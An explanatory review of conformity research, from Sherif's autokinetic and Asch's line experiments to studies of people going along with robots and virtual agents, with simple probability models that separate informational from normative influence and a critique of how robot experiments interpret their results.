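# Why people conform to robots and virtual agents: informational and normative influence, and the effect of task uncertainty

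## Two reasons people go along with others

Conformity means changing or choosing an answer to match other people's. Psychologists have studied it in laboratories since the 1930s, usually by asking a person to judge something simple, such as the length of a line, after hearing what others think. More recently, they have replaced those other people with robots, virtual characters and AI systems. The newer experiments take their method and most of their vocabulary from the older ones, in particular from one design in which the question had no clear answer and another in which the answer was obvious.

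### Sherif's moving light

A small, stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift, an illusion psychologists call the autokinetic effect. Observers can see nothing else to judge the light's position against, so they can't say with confidence how far it moved. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, used the effect because of this uncertainty. His participants sat five metres from the light and pressed a key when they saw it move. The light went out two seconds later, and they estimated how far it had moved.

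Nineteen people first made 100 estimates each on their own. Each settled on a personal range and a typical value within it, with medians from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. Sherif then tested 40 other people in groups of two or three, who called out their estimates in the dark. In half of the groups, people judged alone for one session and then together for three, and their estimates drew closer. One pair's medians were 6.81 inches apart in the solo session and 0.34 inches apart by the third joint session. The other groups started together and converged at once. When their members later judged alone, they stayed close to the group's value, and in their four pairs, the partners' solo medians differed by 0.18 to 0.73 inches. Only about a quarter of the participants told Sherif that the others had influenced them.

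These groups contained only real participants. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (Sherif, 1937), a follow-up, added a confederate, a group member whose answers the experimenter had scripted. Seven people each judged the light beside the same confederate, who kept his estimates within an inch of an assigned value. That value rose in one-inch steps from 2 inches for the first person to 8 for the seventh. Each person then came back and judged alone, and their medians rose in exactly the order of the assigned values, from 2.62 inches to 7.83. The sample was very small, and Sherif had not measured the participants' judgments beforehand, but chance would rarely put all seven medians in that order.

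Six of the seven also placed more of their 50 estimates inside the confederate's range when he was gone than when he sat next to them. For the last person, the count rose from 17 to 40. One participant admitted resenting the confederate's run of similar answers and overshooting to avoid following him. Another person's presence can evidently push someone away from an answer as well as towards it.

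### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch wanted to know what people do when a group contradicts a plain fact. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), he seated one male student with a group of confederates, usually seven to nine of them. They took turns in seating order saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, and the real participant answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical trials, the confederates unanimously named a wrong line, which differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Researchers now call this setup the Asch paradigm.

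Asch also needed a solo baseline, the error rate of people who do the same task without seeing anyone else's answers. He had 37 students write down their judgments alone, and they erred on 0.7 per cent of the critical comparisons. The 123 students who faced a majority erred on 36.8 per cent. These students made only three errors in 738 answers when the confederates answered correctly. Of the 123, 29 never erred on a critical trial, and six erred on all twelve. Most answers on critical trials were still correct, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, objects that retellings of the experiment tend to omit this.

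The effect depended on the make-up of the group. Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that participants facing a single opponent erred only 3.6 per cent of the time. Two opponents raised the figure to 13.6 per cent and three to 31.8 per cent, but more than three added little. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Participants also erred less when the group's mistake was larger. In a variation with pairs of lines, they erred on 56.7 per cent of trials when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and on 25.7 per cent when they differed by three quarters of an inch.

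Asch's results have replicated reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and about 200 participants and found errors on 33 per cent of critical trials. The rate fell to 25 per cent among participants who earned a franc for each correct answer. An earlier meta-analysis that Franzen and Mader cite found an average of 25 per cent across 44 strict replications.

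### Informational and normative influence

Asch interviewed participants who had gone along with the group in naming a line that was visibly wrong. Some of those who yielded most had quickly decided that they were mistaken and the group was right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide by blending in. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two kinds of influence informational and normative, and the terms are still used.

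In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as accepting what another person says "as evidence about reality". People influenced this way go along because they think the others' answer is likely to be correct. The paper defined normative influence as conforming to another person's positive expectations, which create good feeling when met and alienation when not. People influenced this way go along to gain approval or to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing.

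To separate the two, they ran Asch's task on students at New York University with three apparent fellow participants. Each student judged the lines once while they were in view and once from memory a few seconds after they were removed, for a total of 24 critical trials. In the face-to-face condition, three confederates sat in the room and spoke their answers. In the anonymous condition, partitions hid the participants from one another, everyone answered by pressing a button, and an assistant controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. The group-goal condition kept the partitions and buttons but added a prize of theatre tickets for every member of the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest errors.

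| Condition | Participants | Errors, lines in view (of 12) | Errors, from memory (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | 13 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous with group goal | 15 | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |

The figures are mean errors per person in the direction of the others' wrong answer. Hiding participants from one another behind partitions lowered errors by only about one in 24, so most of the influence remained. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this remaining influence largely to information, since three other people with no reason to lie had seen something different. They thought full anonymity would have lowered errors further, because their questionnaires revealed that many students had not realised that the others could not identify their answers. The study had no group that judged alone and relied on Asch's control group,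 which had never judged from memory. This matters little for the lines in view, where participants made 2.77 errors in 12 judgements, against fewer than one in Asch's control group.

The group goal more than doubled the errors, even though every wrong answer reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 participants in that condition spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, and none in the plain anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that even a trivial, artificial group creates normative influence. Another explanation could be that the prize gave everyone a reason to look carefully, which made the others' answers better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard countered that the others in both conditions were strangers who seemed equally able and willing to judge correctly. The questionnaire replies support their explanation but do not rule out the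 other.

They also gave some participants in the anonymous condition a reason to stand by their own judgment, by having them write down an answer before seeing the others' lights. When participants signed the sheet and knew that the experimenter would collect it, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. When they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial, errors fell only to 3.90. Normative influence can therefore also work against the group, because people dislike being seen to change an answer they have already given.

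Deutsch and Gerard stressed that the two influences usually occur together. A participant in Asch's experiment had good reason to think that eight people who agreed were right, and could only disagree with them out loud. Participants made more errors on the memory trials than on the visual ones in all three conditions. This fits the idea that people rely on others more when they are less sure of themselves, but Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to strengthen both influences. An error on a critical trial therefore does not by itself show what caused it.

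### Public compliance and private acceptance

Why people go along with a group is separate from what they end up believing. Public compliance means giving the group's answer while still believing another, while private acceptance means coming to believe the group's answer. Teaching materials tend to link each outcome to one of the two influences. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, treats private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence, and Simply Psychology's *Understanding Conformity* associates normative influence with compliance.

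The matching works well as a first guess. Sherif's participants kept to the group's value in later sessions where nobody else was listening, as people would if they had accepted it. Asch's participants behaved more like people who were complying. In one variation, Asch let 14 students write their answers while the confederates still spoke theirs, and errors dropped from 36.8 to 12.5 per cent. The written answers were not fully private, since all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

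This matching doesn't hold in every case. Some of Asch's participants accepted the group's answer without ever complying. They told him that they had come to think the majority was correct, but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Experimenters also can't settle the matter just by asking participants, because people are poor judges of their own conformity. Every participant who yielded in Asch's study underestimated how often he had done so.

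### Machines in place of people

In this literature, an artificial agent is a robot, an on-screen or virtual-reality character, a computer or an AI system that gives answers. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) includes experiments with humanoid robots that judge lines or form past tenses, virtual-reality characters seated around an Asch task, and assistants that answer quiz questions by voice or text. Theorists disagree about whether such agents can exert normative influence. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's "computers are social actors" hypothesis holds that people automatically and unconsciously apply social rules to machines. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Nass and his collaborators found that users rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different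 one did, as if to spare its feelings. If the response is that automatic, a group of robots should create social pressure much as a group of people does. Deutsch and Gerard had assumed the opposite. They imagined a person who judges two lines and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result. They wrote that the person might well change the answer, but that one could hardly call the influence normative.

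### Three meanings of "more"

A statement that people conform more to robots leaves out what the "more" is measured against, and there are at least three candidates.

Conforming to robots can mean giving the robots' wrong answer more often than people working alone would. This comparison shows only that the robots had some influence. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) designed the experiment in *Humans Conform to Robots* to make it. Participants chose the picture that best fitted a word and then had a chance to change their choice. One group saw what three robots had chosen before making their final choice, and the other did not. No group saw choices made by people, so the experiment cannot show whether robots influence people more or less than other people do.

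The claim that people conform to robots can also mean that they conform more to robots than to humans on the same task. Testing this requires a human group as well. Vollmer and colleagues included one in their study of adults, who judged lines alone, with three human confederates or with three small robots. This design lets researchers compare the robot condition with both solo judges and human groups, but only on the task tested.

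Or it can mean that people conform more to robots on a hard task than on an easy one. To test this, the experimenter has to vary the difficulty and measure how people perform alone at each level, because people make more mistakes on hard tasks even when no one is influencing them.

Some invented figures show how much these can differ. Suppose people working alone err on 2 per cent of easy trials and 20 per cent of hard ones. When robots give wrong answers, the rates are 5 and 30 per cent, and when humans do, they are 35 and 60. The robots then raise the error rate by 3 points on the easy task and 10 on the hard one, so people conform to them on both tasks, and more on the hard one. They also conform far less to robots than to humans on both. If the hard-task rate with robots had been 23 per cent, errors would still have more than quadrupled from the easy task to the hard one, but the robots'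 influence would have been 3 points on each.

According to a common summary of the research, people conform less to robots on simple perceptual tasks and more on uncertain ones, such as judging emotions. "Less" most naturally means less than to humans, but "more" could refer to any of the three comparisons, and each would need a different experiment to support it.

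## Why an unclear answer gives others more influence

The idea that people follow robots more on uncertain tasks comes from research on human groups. Someone who is guessing has more to learn from others than someone who can see the answer. Task uncertainty means how unsure a person is of the right answer when answering alone. Researchers measure it by how many errors people make alone, how widely their answers vary, or how confident they say they are. Some arithmetic turns the idea into predictions, including cases in which a harder task should make no difference to how much people conform.

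### Combining two estimates

Suppose a person estimates that a rope is 200 cm long and then learns that someone else has estimated 220 cm. Let s_own be the typical size of the person's own error (its standard deviation) and s_other the typical size of the other's. If the two errors are unbiased and independent, and the person moves a fraction w of the way towards the other estimate, the expected squared error of the revised estimate is

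(1 − w)² × s_own² + w² × s_other²

This is smallest when

w = (1/s_other²) / (1/s_other² + 1/s_own²)

The best revision weights each estimate by its precision, which statisticians define as 1/s², where s is the estimate's typical error. Suppose one person estimates 200 cm and another, whose typical error is 5 cm, estimates 220 cm. If the first person's typical error is 10 cm, they should give the other estimate a weight of 0.8 and answer 216 cm. If their typical error is 1 cm, they should give it a weight of about 0.04 and answer 200.8 cm.

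w depends only on the ratio of the two errors. If bad light made both people's errors ten times larger, w would not change. Two people who think they are equally good at the task should meet halfway, however hard it is. Uncertainty gives others more influence only when it affects a person's own judgment more than that person thinks it affects the others' judgment.

Experimenters can measure w by dividing the distance a person moved by the distance between the two answers. *Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups*, a study in which people chose punishments for a series of scenarios, used this ratio to measure conformity. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, 132 people estimated percentages and could revise their estimates after seeing a peer's. The average weight on the peer's estimate was 0.37. It was higher when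 participants were unsure of their own estimate and when the peer was more confident, and the peer's confidence mattered more to participants who were unsure. The formula predicts all three effects for errors of the size used above. When s_own is 10, halving s_other from 10 to 5 raises w from 0.5 to 0.8. When s_own is 1, the same change raises w only from 0.01 to 0.04.

The average of 0.37, however, is clearly below the value of about 0.5 expected from people with no reason to think themselves better than their peers. Other experiments have also found that people favour their own first answer. The best-fitting model in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* included the person's certainty and the peer's confidence, as the formula does, but it also included a separate bias towards keeping one's first answer, which shrank as the peer became more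 confident. People seem to adjust their answers in the direction the formula prescribes, but by less than it prescribes.

### Choosing between two answers

Most conformity experiments ask for a choice, and nobody can move 80 per cent of the way from one line to another. For choices, the equivalent of precision is the odds. A person who is 99 per cent sure of an answer holds odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, is four times as likely to name an answer when it is right as when it is wrong. Its disagreement therefore divides the person's odds by four. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the evidence from several independent agents simply adds up:

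log-odds after = log-odds before − (sum of the agents' log-odds)

At 99 per cent confidence, the natural logarithm of the odds is 4.60, and each agent's disagreement subtracts 1.39. If three independent agents disagree, 0.44 remains, which corresponds to 61 per cent confidence. The person should be much less sure but still favour the original answer. A fourth such agent would lower confidence to 28 per cent.

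This changes if the three agents are copies of one program looking at the same picture. They will all make the same mistake, so the second and third answers add no information to the first, and the person should remain 96 per cent sure. Agents that share some of their errors, because they use the same sensor or learned from similar data, count for more than one agent but less than three independent ones.

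A person who starts out only 60 per cent sure should yield to a single agent of this kind, since its disagreement cuts their confidence to 27 per cent. With two options and one agent, people should change their answer whenever they think the agent's accuracy is higher than their own confidence.

When several agents agree, a small change in their assumed accuracy can greatly change their influence. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) simulated Asch's experiment as a series of such updates and assumed that each group member had a 0.85 probability of being right. At that accuracy, three independent opponents would reduce a person's confidence from 99 per cent to 35 per cent, but at 0.80 the person would have kept their original answer.

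This arithmetic makes the behaviour of Asch's participants look less foolish. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* points out that people reasonably expect others to be unbiased and accurate on a simple perceptual task, so going along with several who agree could be a sensible use of evidence, whether or not pressure also plays a part.

The argument predicts more conformity than Asch observed. If a participant treated the task as a choice between two lines and assumed that everyone present was as accurate as Asch's solo judges, who were right 99.3 per cent of the time, their confidence in their own answer should have fallen to 50 per cent after one person disagreed and below 1 per cent after two. But participants facing two opponents gave the wrong answer only 13.6 per cent of the time. The calculation also implies that a group of equally able people should be more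 persuasive on easy tasks, where each member is more reliable, but Asch found that groups were more persuasive on harder ones.

One way to repair the model is to allow for mistakes that the whole group shares. The others may have misunderstood the instructions, be playing a joke, or have repeated what the first speaker said. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that something like this would make everyone name the same wrong line. Then even a very large group can't shift the odds by more than a factor of about 100. Someone who began 99.9 per cent sure would still be about 91 per cent sure, while someone who began at 95 per cent would drop to about 16 per cent. With this cap, the model predicts that a clear view of the lines limits the group's influence, and that adding more members soon makes little difference. Both predictions fit Asch's results, although he didn't measure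 how likely participants thought a shared mistake was.

### Adding the cost of disagreeing

So far the person cares only about being right. To include normative influence, let V be the value of being right and N the social gain from agreeing, which includes any awkwardness avoided. Let p be the remaining probability that the person's own answer is right, after taking the others' answers into account. Sticking to that answer is worth pV on average. Switching is worth (1 − p)V + N. The person should therefore yield when

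N > V(2p − 1)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from yielding. It is nearly V for someone who is certain and zero for someone who thinks their own answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. With more than two options, 2p − 1 becomes the difference between the probabilities of the two answers in question. The table applies the rule to the cases above, first with no social pressure and then with a social gain equal to 30 per cent of V.

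| Starting confidence and agents | Remaining confidence | Cost of yielding, as a share of V | Yields with no pressure? | Yields with N = 0.3V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, others' answers ignored as evidence | 99% | 0.98 | No | No |
| 99%, three copies of one agent | 96% | 0.92 | No | No |
| 99%, three independent agents | 61% | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| 60%, others' answers ignored as evidence | 60% | 0.20 | No | Yes |
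| 60%, one agent | 27% | −0.45 | Yes | Yes |

The two rows in which the person ignores the others' answers as evidence matter most for interpreting experiments. This person wants only to avoid standing out. Even so, the same pressure produces no conformity at 99 per cent confidence and full conformity at 60 per cent, because a person who is less sure of their answer loses less by abandoning it. If conformity rises when an experimenter makes a task harder, informational influence may be the cause, but purely normative influence would produce the same rise.

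When uncertainty is extreme, normative influence may take over. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), a paper on language models that also reviews research on people, describes neurocomputational theories in which informational influence dominates while uncertainty is manageable, but extreme ambiguity can push people to agree in order to reduce conflict and gain social validation. The inequality allows for this. If nobody in the group has any idea of the answer, the others' choices provide no evidence, but a person also loses almost nothing by yielding, so a very small N is enough.

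The rule covers only what people say. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes a model by Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner that gives each person both a private belief and a stated one. The private belief moves towards what others state, and the stated belief is a compromise between honesty and fitting in. One parameter sets how much a person conforms, and it is negative for someone who prefers to contradict the group. Because people in this model learn from each other's stated beliefs, they treat even polite agreement as evidence.

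### What happens when accuracy pays

Varying difficulty alone can't separate the two influences, but also varying the value of being right, V, comes closer. If people treat the others' answers only as pressure, they keep thinking their own answer is more likely to be right, so p never falls below 0.5 and raising V can only make yielding less attractive. Higher stakes should then reduce conformity on easy and hard tasks alike. If people treat the others' answers as evidence, p can fall below 0.5 on a hard task. Yielding is then the better bet, and a larger reward gives people who dislike looking like followers a reason to yield anyway. A rise in conformity when accuracy is rewarded more is therefore hard to explain by pressure alone.

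Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, ran this test on human groups. Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the procedure. Each participant sat with two confederates and saw a photograph of one person, then a line-up of four people that included that person, sometimes in different clothes. Everyone called out a number from 1 to 4. On the critical trials, both confederates answered first and named the same wrong person. In the easy version, participants saw the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

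The experimenters also varied how much the answers mattered. They told some participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told the others that it was only a pilot study. On the easy version, participants with more at stake conformed less. Franzen and Mader report that conformity without the incentive was close to the level Asch had found, and that the incentive cut it by about half, to 15 per cent. On the hard version, participants with more at stake conformed more, and Baron and colleagues found this increase again in a second study.

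This is what the model predicts if the influence is mostly normative on the easy line-ups and at least partly informational on the hard ones, and Open Textbooks interprets the result the same way. The result is better evidence for informational influence than a simple difference between easy and hard tasks would have been. However, the first study had only 90 participants across four conditions, and Franzen and Mader suspect that the small sample may explain why the effect changed direction. The instructions could also have increased N, not just V (the value of being right), because people who believe they are taking a test of eyewitness ability may worry more about looking incompetent in front of others.

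Other experiments with incentives have had mixed results. Franzen and Mader's own participants, who judged lines, conformed less when they were paid for accuracy. In an online experiment that they review, Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and paid up to $3 for a correct answer. Payment made people choose the popular answer more often. Franzen and Mader treat such results as conflicting, but the difference in difficulty could explain both, since judging which line is longer is much easier than answering trivia questions. A study by Andersson and colleagues, also in the review, fits this explanation less well. Participants predicted stock prices, a highly uncertain task, and paying individuals for accuracy reduced conformity. The model can explain this result if participants thought that the others knew no more about future prices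 than they did. That is a guess made after the fact, and few of these studies measured such beliefs.

Greenberg and Liljeholm (2021), in *Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice*, varied the group's expertise. They trained 37 students on six slots of a gambling board, which paid out with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The students then chose between pairs of slots after seeing the choices of 16 supposed earlier players, each labelled as a high or low earner. Students very rarely followed a majority of low earners to the worse slot. When the majority consisted mostly of high earners, students who remembered the probabilities less accurately followed it to the worse slot more often. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.56 or −0.44, depending on who was in the minority.

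Precision weighting predicts both results, since people should rely more on others who know more than they do. Self-esteem, which the researchers had expected to reflect normative motives, did not reliably predict conformity. The other players were icons on a screen and the money was imaginary, so the study was poorly suited to detecting social pressure. Greenberg and Liljeholm also warn against interpreting every effect of competence as informational. They discuss an experiment in which Costanzo and colleagues used false feedback to convince some participants that they were bad at judging sizes. Those participants conformed more to a group of apparent experts than to non-experts. They may have wanted better information, but people who have just been told they are incompetent may also care more about belonging, especially to a high-status group.

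### Harder sums and less obvious lines

Arithmetic problems have definite answers, but people can still be unsure of them. According to Save My Exams' *Asch & Variables for Conformity*, a set of student revision notes, Lucas and colleagues gave people easy and hard maths problems in 2006 and found that they conformed to wrong answers more often on the hard ones. This supports the claim that difficulty increases conformity but doesn't show why, because people who can't solve a problem have both more to learn from others and less to lose by agreeing with them.

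The largest body of evidence on human conformity comes from Asch's line-judgement task. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. They included only studies in which one adult did the task against a unanimous group of at least two others. On average, participants gave the group's wrong answer on 29 per cent of critical trials, with a range from 0 to 60 per cent across studies.

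Bond and Smith measured the ambiguity of the lines by the size of the group's error in inches. A small error means that the wrong line looks nearly right. In the 97 American experiments, they found more conformity when the error was smaller, after controlling for other features such as group size. The relationship was modest, as each extra inch of error reduced the conformity effect by about 0.17 standard deviations, against an average effect of 0.92. When they analysed all the countries together, the relationship was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

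This is weaker support than one might expect from the large effect Asch found when he varied the size of the error himself. The meta-analysis was not well suited to finding the effect. Nearly all the experiments used lines that people judging alone almost never got wrong, so task uncertainty hardly varied, and Bond and Smith left out experiments that had participants judge from memory. The studies they compared also differed in many ways besides the lines. The size of the group's error is an imperfect measure of task uncertainty, because a larger error not only makes people surer of their own answer but also makes the others look less competent or less sincere.

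The same analysis provides some evidence about normative influence. Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the group would not learn their answers, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments had kept answers from the group, so Bond and Smith could easily have missed a moderate effect. When they analyzed only studies that used Asch's 1956 lines and removed four outliers, people conformed significantly less if their answers were private.

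Culture had a more consistent effect. Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people value group harmony more, and this held for measures of cultural values from three separate surveys. In most of the non-American studies that tested people alone, they judged the lines almost perfectly, so the difference probably doesn't come from how well people could see the answer. It fits better with people valuing agreement more, which would be a larger N in the model. Bond and Smith concede that people in different cultures might also differ in how confident they are in the same correct judgment.

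### Carrying the predictions over to robots

Some predictions about robots follow from the model and a modest assumption about how people see them. If people think of three identical robots as copies of one program, the robots' agreement should persuade them less than agreement among three humans who judge independently, even if they think each robot is as accurate as each human. And if robots exert no social pressure, people should almost never follow them when the answer is obvious, because people who are 99 per cent sure would have to think the robots were remarkably accurate to change their minds on the evidence alone.

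Robots might also become as influential as humans as a task gets harder, even if nobody thinks robots are especially good at it. Suppose agreeing with humans is worth 0.3V and agreeing with robots only 0.05V, and that people treat neither group's answers as evidence. They will yield to humans when their confidence in their own answer is below 65 per cent, but to robots only when it is below 52.5 per cent. People will therefore follow neither group on a very easy task and both on a very hard one, so the difference in influence is greatest at intermediate difficulty.

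The prediction that people will follow robots more on emotions than on lines depends on what people believe machines are good at. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure about a line and 60 per cent sure what a face expresses. If they think a robot is 80 per cent accurate on both, its disagreement will change their answer about the face but not about the line. If they think the robot reads faces correctly only 55 per cent of the time, its disagreement will lower their confidence about the face from 60 to 55 per cent, and without social pressure they will keep their answer. An easier task can even produce more conformity than a harder one if people trust the machine more on it. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a sum should give way to a machine they believe is right 99 per cent of the time.

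People can also give more weight to a machine's information than to a person's while responding less to the machine socially. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, participants worked on a visual task with what they thought was a human partner, and gave more weight to the partner's opinion when the partner had been giving weight to theirs. They did not reciprocate in this way with a computer partner, although its advice influenced them more than the human partner's did.

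## How experiments separate being persuaded from being pressured

Experimenters can't tell just from a wrong answer whether a person was persuaded or pressured, so they need a way to change one influence without changing the other. They can hide people's answers from the group, let people revise a first answer, control how much people learn about what the group thinks, ask people for their reasons, or test them again alone, though each method depends on an assumption that may be false.

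### Hiding the answer from the group

If nobody in the group will learn a person's answer, disagreeing should carry little social risk, and any remaining influence is presumably informational. *Majority rules*, a review of how people learn from agreement among others, concentrates on experiments with private answers for this reason. Most such experiments compare people who answer aloud with different people who answer privately. In a study by Abrams and colleagues, for example, participants conformed on 58 per cent of trials in public and 33 per cent in private.

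Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, point out a flaw in comparing public with private answers. A participant who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group for that reason. Private conformity would then understate how much people learn from others.

Sowden and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiment by having everyone type at times. Each of 21 women sat with three female confederates and judged the shade of a grey square on a scale from 0 to 100. A laptop showed each person whether to say or type her answer on that trial, supposedly because the study was about preparing speech and hand movements. The task was easy, and participants who judged without hearing the others missed the correct shade by only 1.4 points on average. When the confederates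 gave answers about 15 points off, participants moved towards them by 1.5 points if they typed, so that the group could not hear the answer, and by 4.3 points if they spoke, compared with trials on which the confederates were right. The researchers attribute the 1.5 points to informational influence and the additional 2.8 points in spoken answers to normative influence. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but each was reliably above zero.

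Subtracting private from public conformity assumes that privacy removes all the pressure, but it may not, since typed answers still reach the experimenter. It also assumes that the two influences add together. In the social-cost model, someone who starts 99 per cent sure and faces three independent agents yields only if disagreeing is also awkward. This person would not conform in private, so the subtraction would make all of their conformity look normative, even though they would not have yielded without the agents' evidence either. The problem is smaller on a sliding scale like the one for the grey squares, where people can move a little, than in a choice between two lines.

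### Answering once or revising a first answer

Asch's participants answered once, after hearing the group, so the experimenter never learned what a particular person would have said alone and had to use the answers of other people who were tested alone as a baseline. That works for easy line judgments, which almost nobody gets wrong alone. But on an unclear task, a person who gives the group's answer may have arrived at it independently.

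Researchers can instead have people answer, show them the others' answers and let them answer again. They can then calculate a switch rate, the share of trials on which a person changes a first answer to the agents' different answer. They can also program robots to disagree with whatever the person chose first, which guarantees a conflict even when there is no correct answer. But people tend to defend a first answer, as Deutsch and Gerard found. They may also take an invitation to reconsider as a hint that the experimenter expects a change. To measure that effect, researchers need a control group that gets the same invitation without seeing the others' answers.

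Neither format shows why people conform, since they can switch answers out of doubt or discomfort. The choice of format could still explain why results differ between robot experiments. In experiments by Brandstetter et al. and Vollmer et al., adults who judged lines after a group of robots did not conform. Researchers who let people revise their answers found conformity more often, but some of them also used a task with a less obvious answer than judging lines.

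Volante (2020), in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, varied the response method and the task (arithmetic or judging lines). When participants could change their answers, they conformed to humans under certain task settings but did not conform to robots. Being able to revise an answer is evidently not enough to make people follow robots. When people do follow robots, it is more likely because of the task or what they think the robots are good at.

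### A word game with three robots

In 2018, Salomons and colleagues let people revise their answers in a task that had no obvious right answer. Thirty people each played 20 rounds of a game based on the card game Dixit with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each round, a fourth robot on a screen named a word, such as "irony", and every player picked the one of six whimsical drawings that best represented it. Half of the participants then saw on a shared screen how many players had chosen each drawing, but not who had chosen which. The other half saw only the drawings. Everyone could then pick again. Finally, the fourth robot announced the correct answer, and the screen showed each player's final choice by name.

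In the six critical rounds, all three robots chose the same reasonable drawing, which always differed from the participant's first choice. The robots did not speak, so they could not argue for their choice. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their answer in 29 per cent of critical rounds (26 of 90), compared with 6 per cent (5 of 90) in the control group. About two thirds of the 15 people who saw the robots' choices switched at least once, compared with a fifth of the 15 in the control group.

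The robots clearly influenced people, but González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) note in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* that the comparison does not establish which kind of influence was at work. Participants who saw the robots' choices gained evidence about the answer and also learned that they were about to disagree publicly with three other players. Salomons and colleagues used the order of events in the game and a final questionnaire to decide between the two explanations.

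The experimenters arranged for the robots' first choice to be correct in three of the critical rounds and the participant's in the other three, so they could check whether people stopped following the robots after a mistake.

| In one critical round, the participant | Switched in the next one, if the final answer was right | Switched in the next one, if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the robots' answer | 55% | 29% |
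| Kept their own answer | 25% | 26% |

People who had followed the robots to a correct answer followed them again more than half of the time. People who had followed them to a wrong answer later followed the robots about as rarely as people who had not switched answers, and 56 per cent of those misled never followed the robots again. One participant wrote that they had expected robots to be good at the game but later disregarded them because the robots were mostly wrong.

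We would expect this if the influence was informational. People who follow robots to learn the answer have a reason to stop once the robots prove unreliable, while people who only want to fit in have as much reason to agree after a mistake as before it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may also care less about the approval of a group that looks incompetent. The percentages are also based on at most 26 switches, and the robots were right and wrong on different words and drawings, so their choice may have been more tempting on some items than on others.

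Salomons and colleagues also point to one critical round with a clearer answer. For the word "control", every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. They take this as a sign that peer pressure alone would not make people conform to robots. The social-cost model gives a reason to doubt this, because it predicts that people who are sure of their answer will also resist purely social pressure unless it is strong. The round therefore confirms that uncertainty matters but provides little evidence about why.

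The questionnaire asked participants whether they had ever changed an answer because of the robots, and why. In the group that saw the robots' choices, 69 per cent gave reasons related to competence, such as the robots being smarter or a group being better than an individual, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. On a five-point scale of how much pressure they had felt from the robots to change their answers, this group averaged 2.73 and the control group 1.60. Among the 15 people who saw the robots' choices, those who reported more pressure also switched more often (correlation 0.63).

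These replies seem to contradict each other, but "pressure to change my answers" can mean either doubt about one's own answer or concern about how one looks. A person who sees three others agree on a different drawing and begins to doubt their own choice may call that pressure, even if they don't care how they look. People may also find it embarrassing to write that toy-sized robots made them feel awkward. The published description of the scale also runs from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", so a higher score would mean less pressure, but Salomons and colleagues interpret it as more. The description is most likely a mistake, but if it is correct, the result reverses and the people who switched felt less pressure.

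### Varying what people know about the group

In the 2018 experiment, participants either saw the robots' choices or did not. Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021), in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, added conditions in between. Sixty-three people played a subjective game with three robots and could revise their first answers, and the conditions differed in how much participants learned about the robots' choices. Those who learned more conformed more. Participants who knew they were in the minority also conformed more than those who did not, and reported feeling more pressure. People who reported more pressure conformed more often. Salomons and colleagues concluded that robots cause both informational and normative conformity.

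The first result is the usual argument for informational influence, and González-Oliveras and colleagues interpret it that way in their review of earlier work. But telling people what the robots chose gives them evidence and also tells them what to say to fit in, so both informational and normative influence should grow.

The evidence for normative influence has the same weakness in reverse, because being alone against three robots is informative as well as uncomfortable. Suppose there are two plausible drawings and each robot independently picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. One robot's disagreement then divides a person's odds of being right by 1.5, while disagreement from all three divides them by about 3.4. Even a person who does not care about the robots' approval should therefore switch more often when all three disagree than when only one does.

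The remaining evidence is the participants' reports of pressure, which are ambiguous in the same way as the earlier questionnaire. They are consistent with a social effect, and at least some participants probably felt one, but the case for normative influence from robots is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. A stricter test would show everyone the same robot choices and vary only whether the robots could see the participant's final answer.

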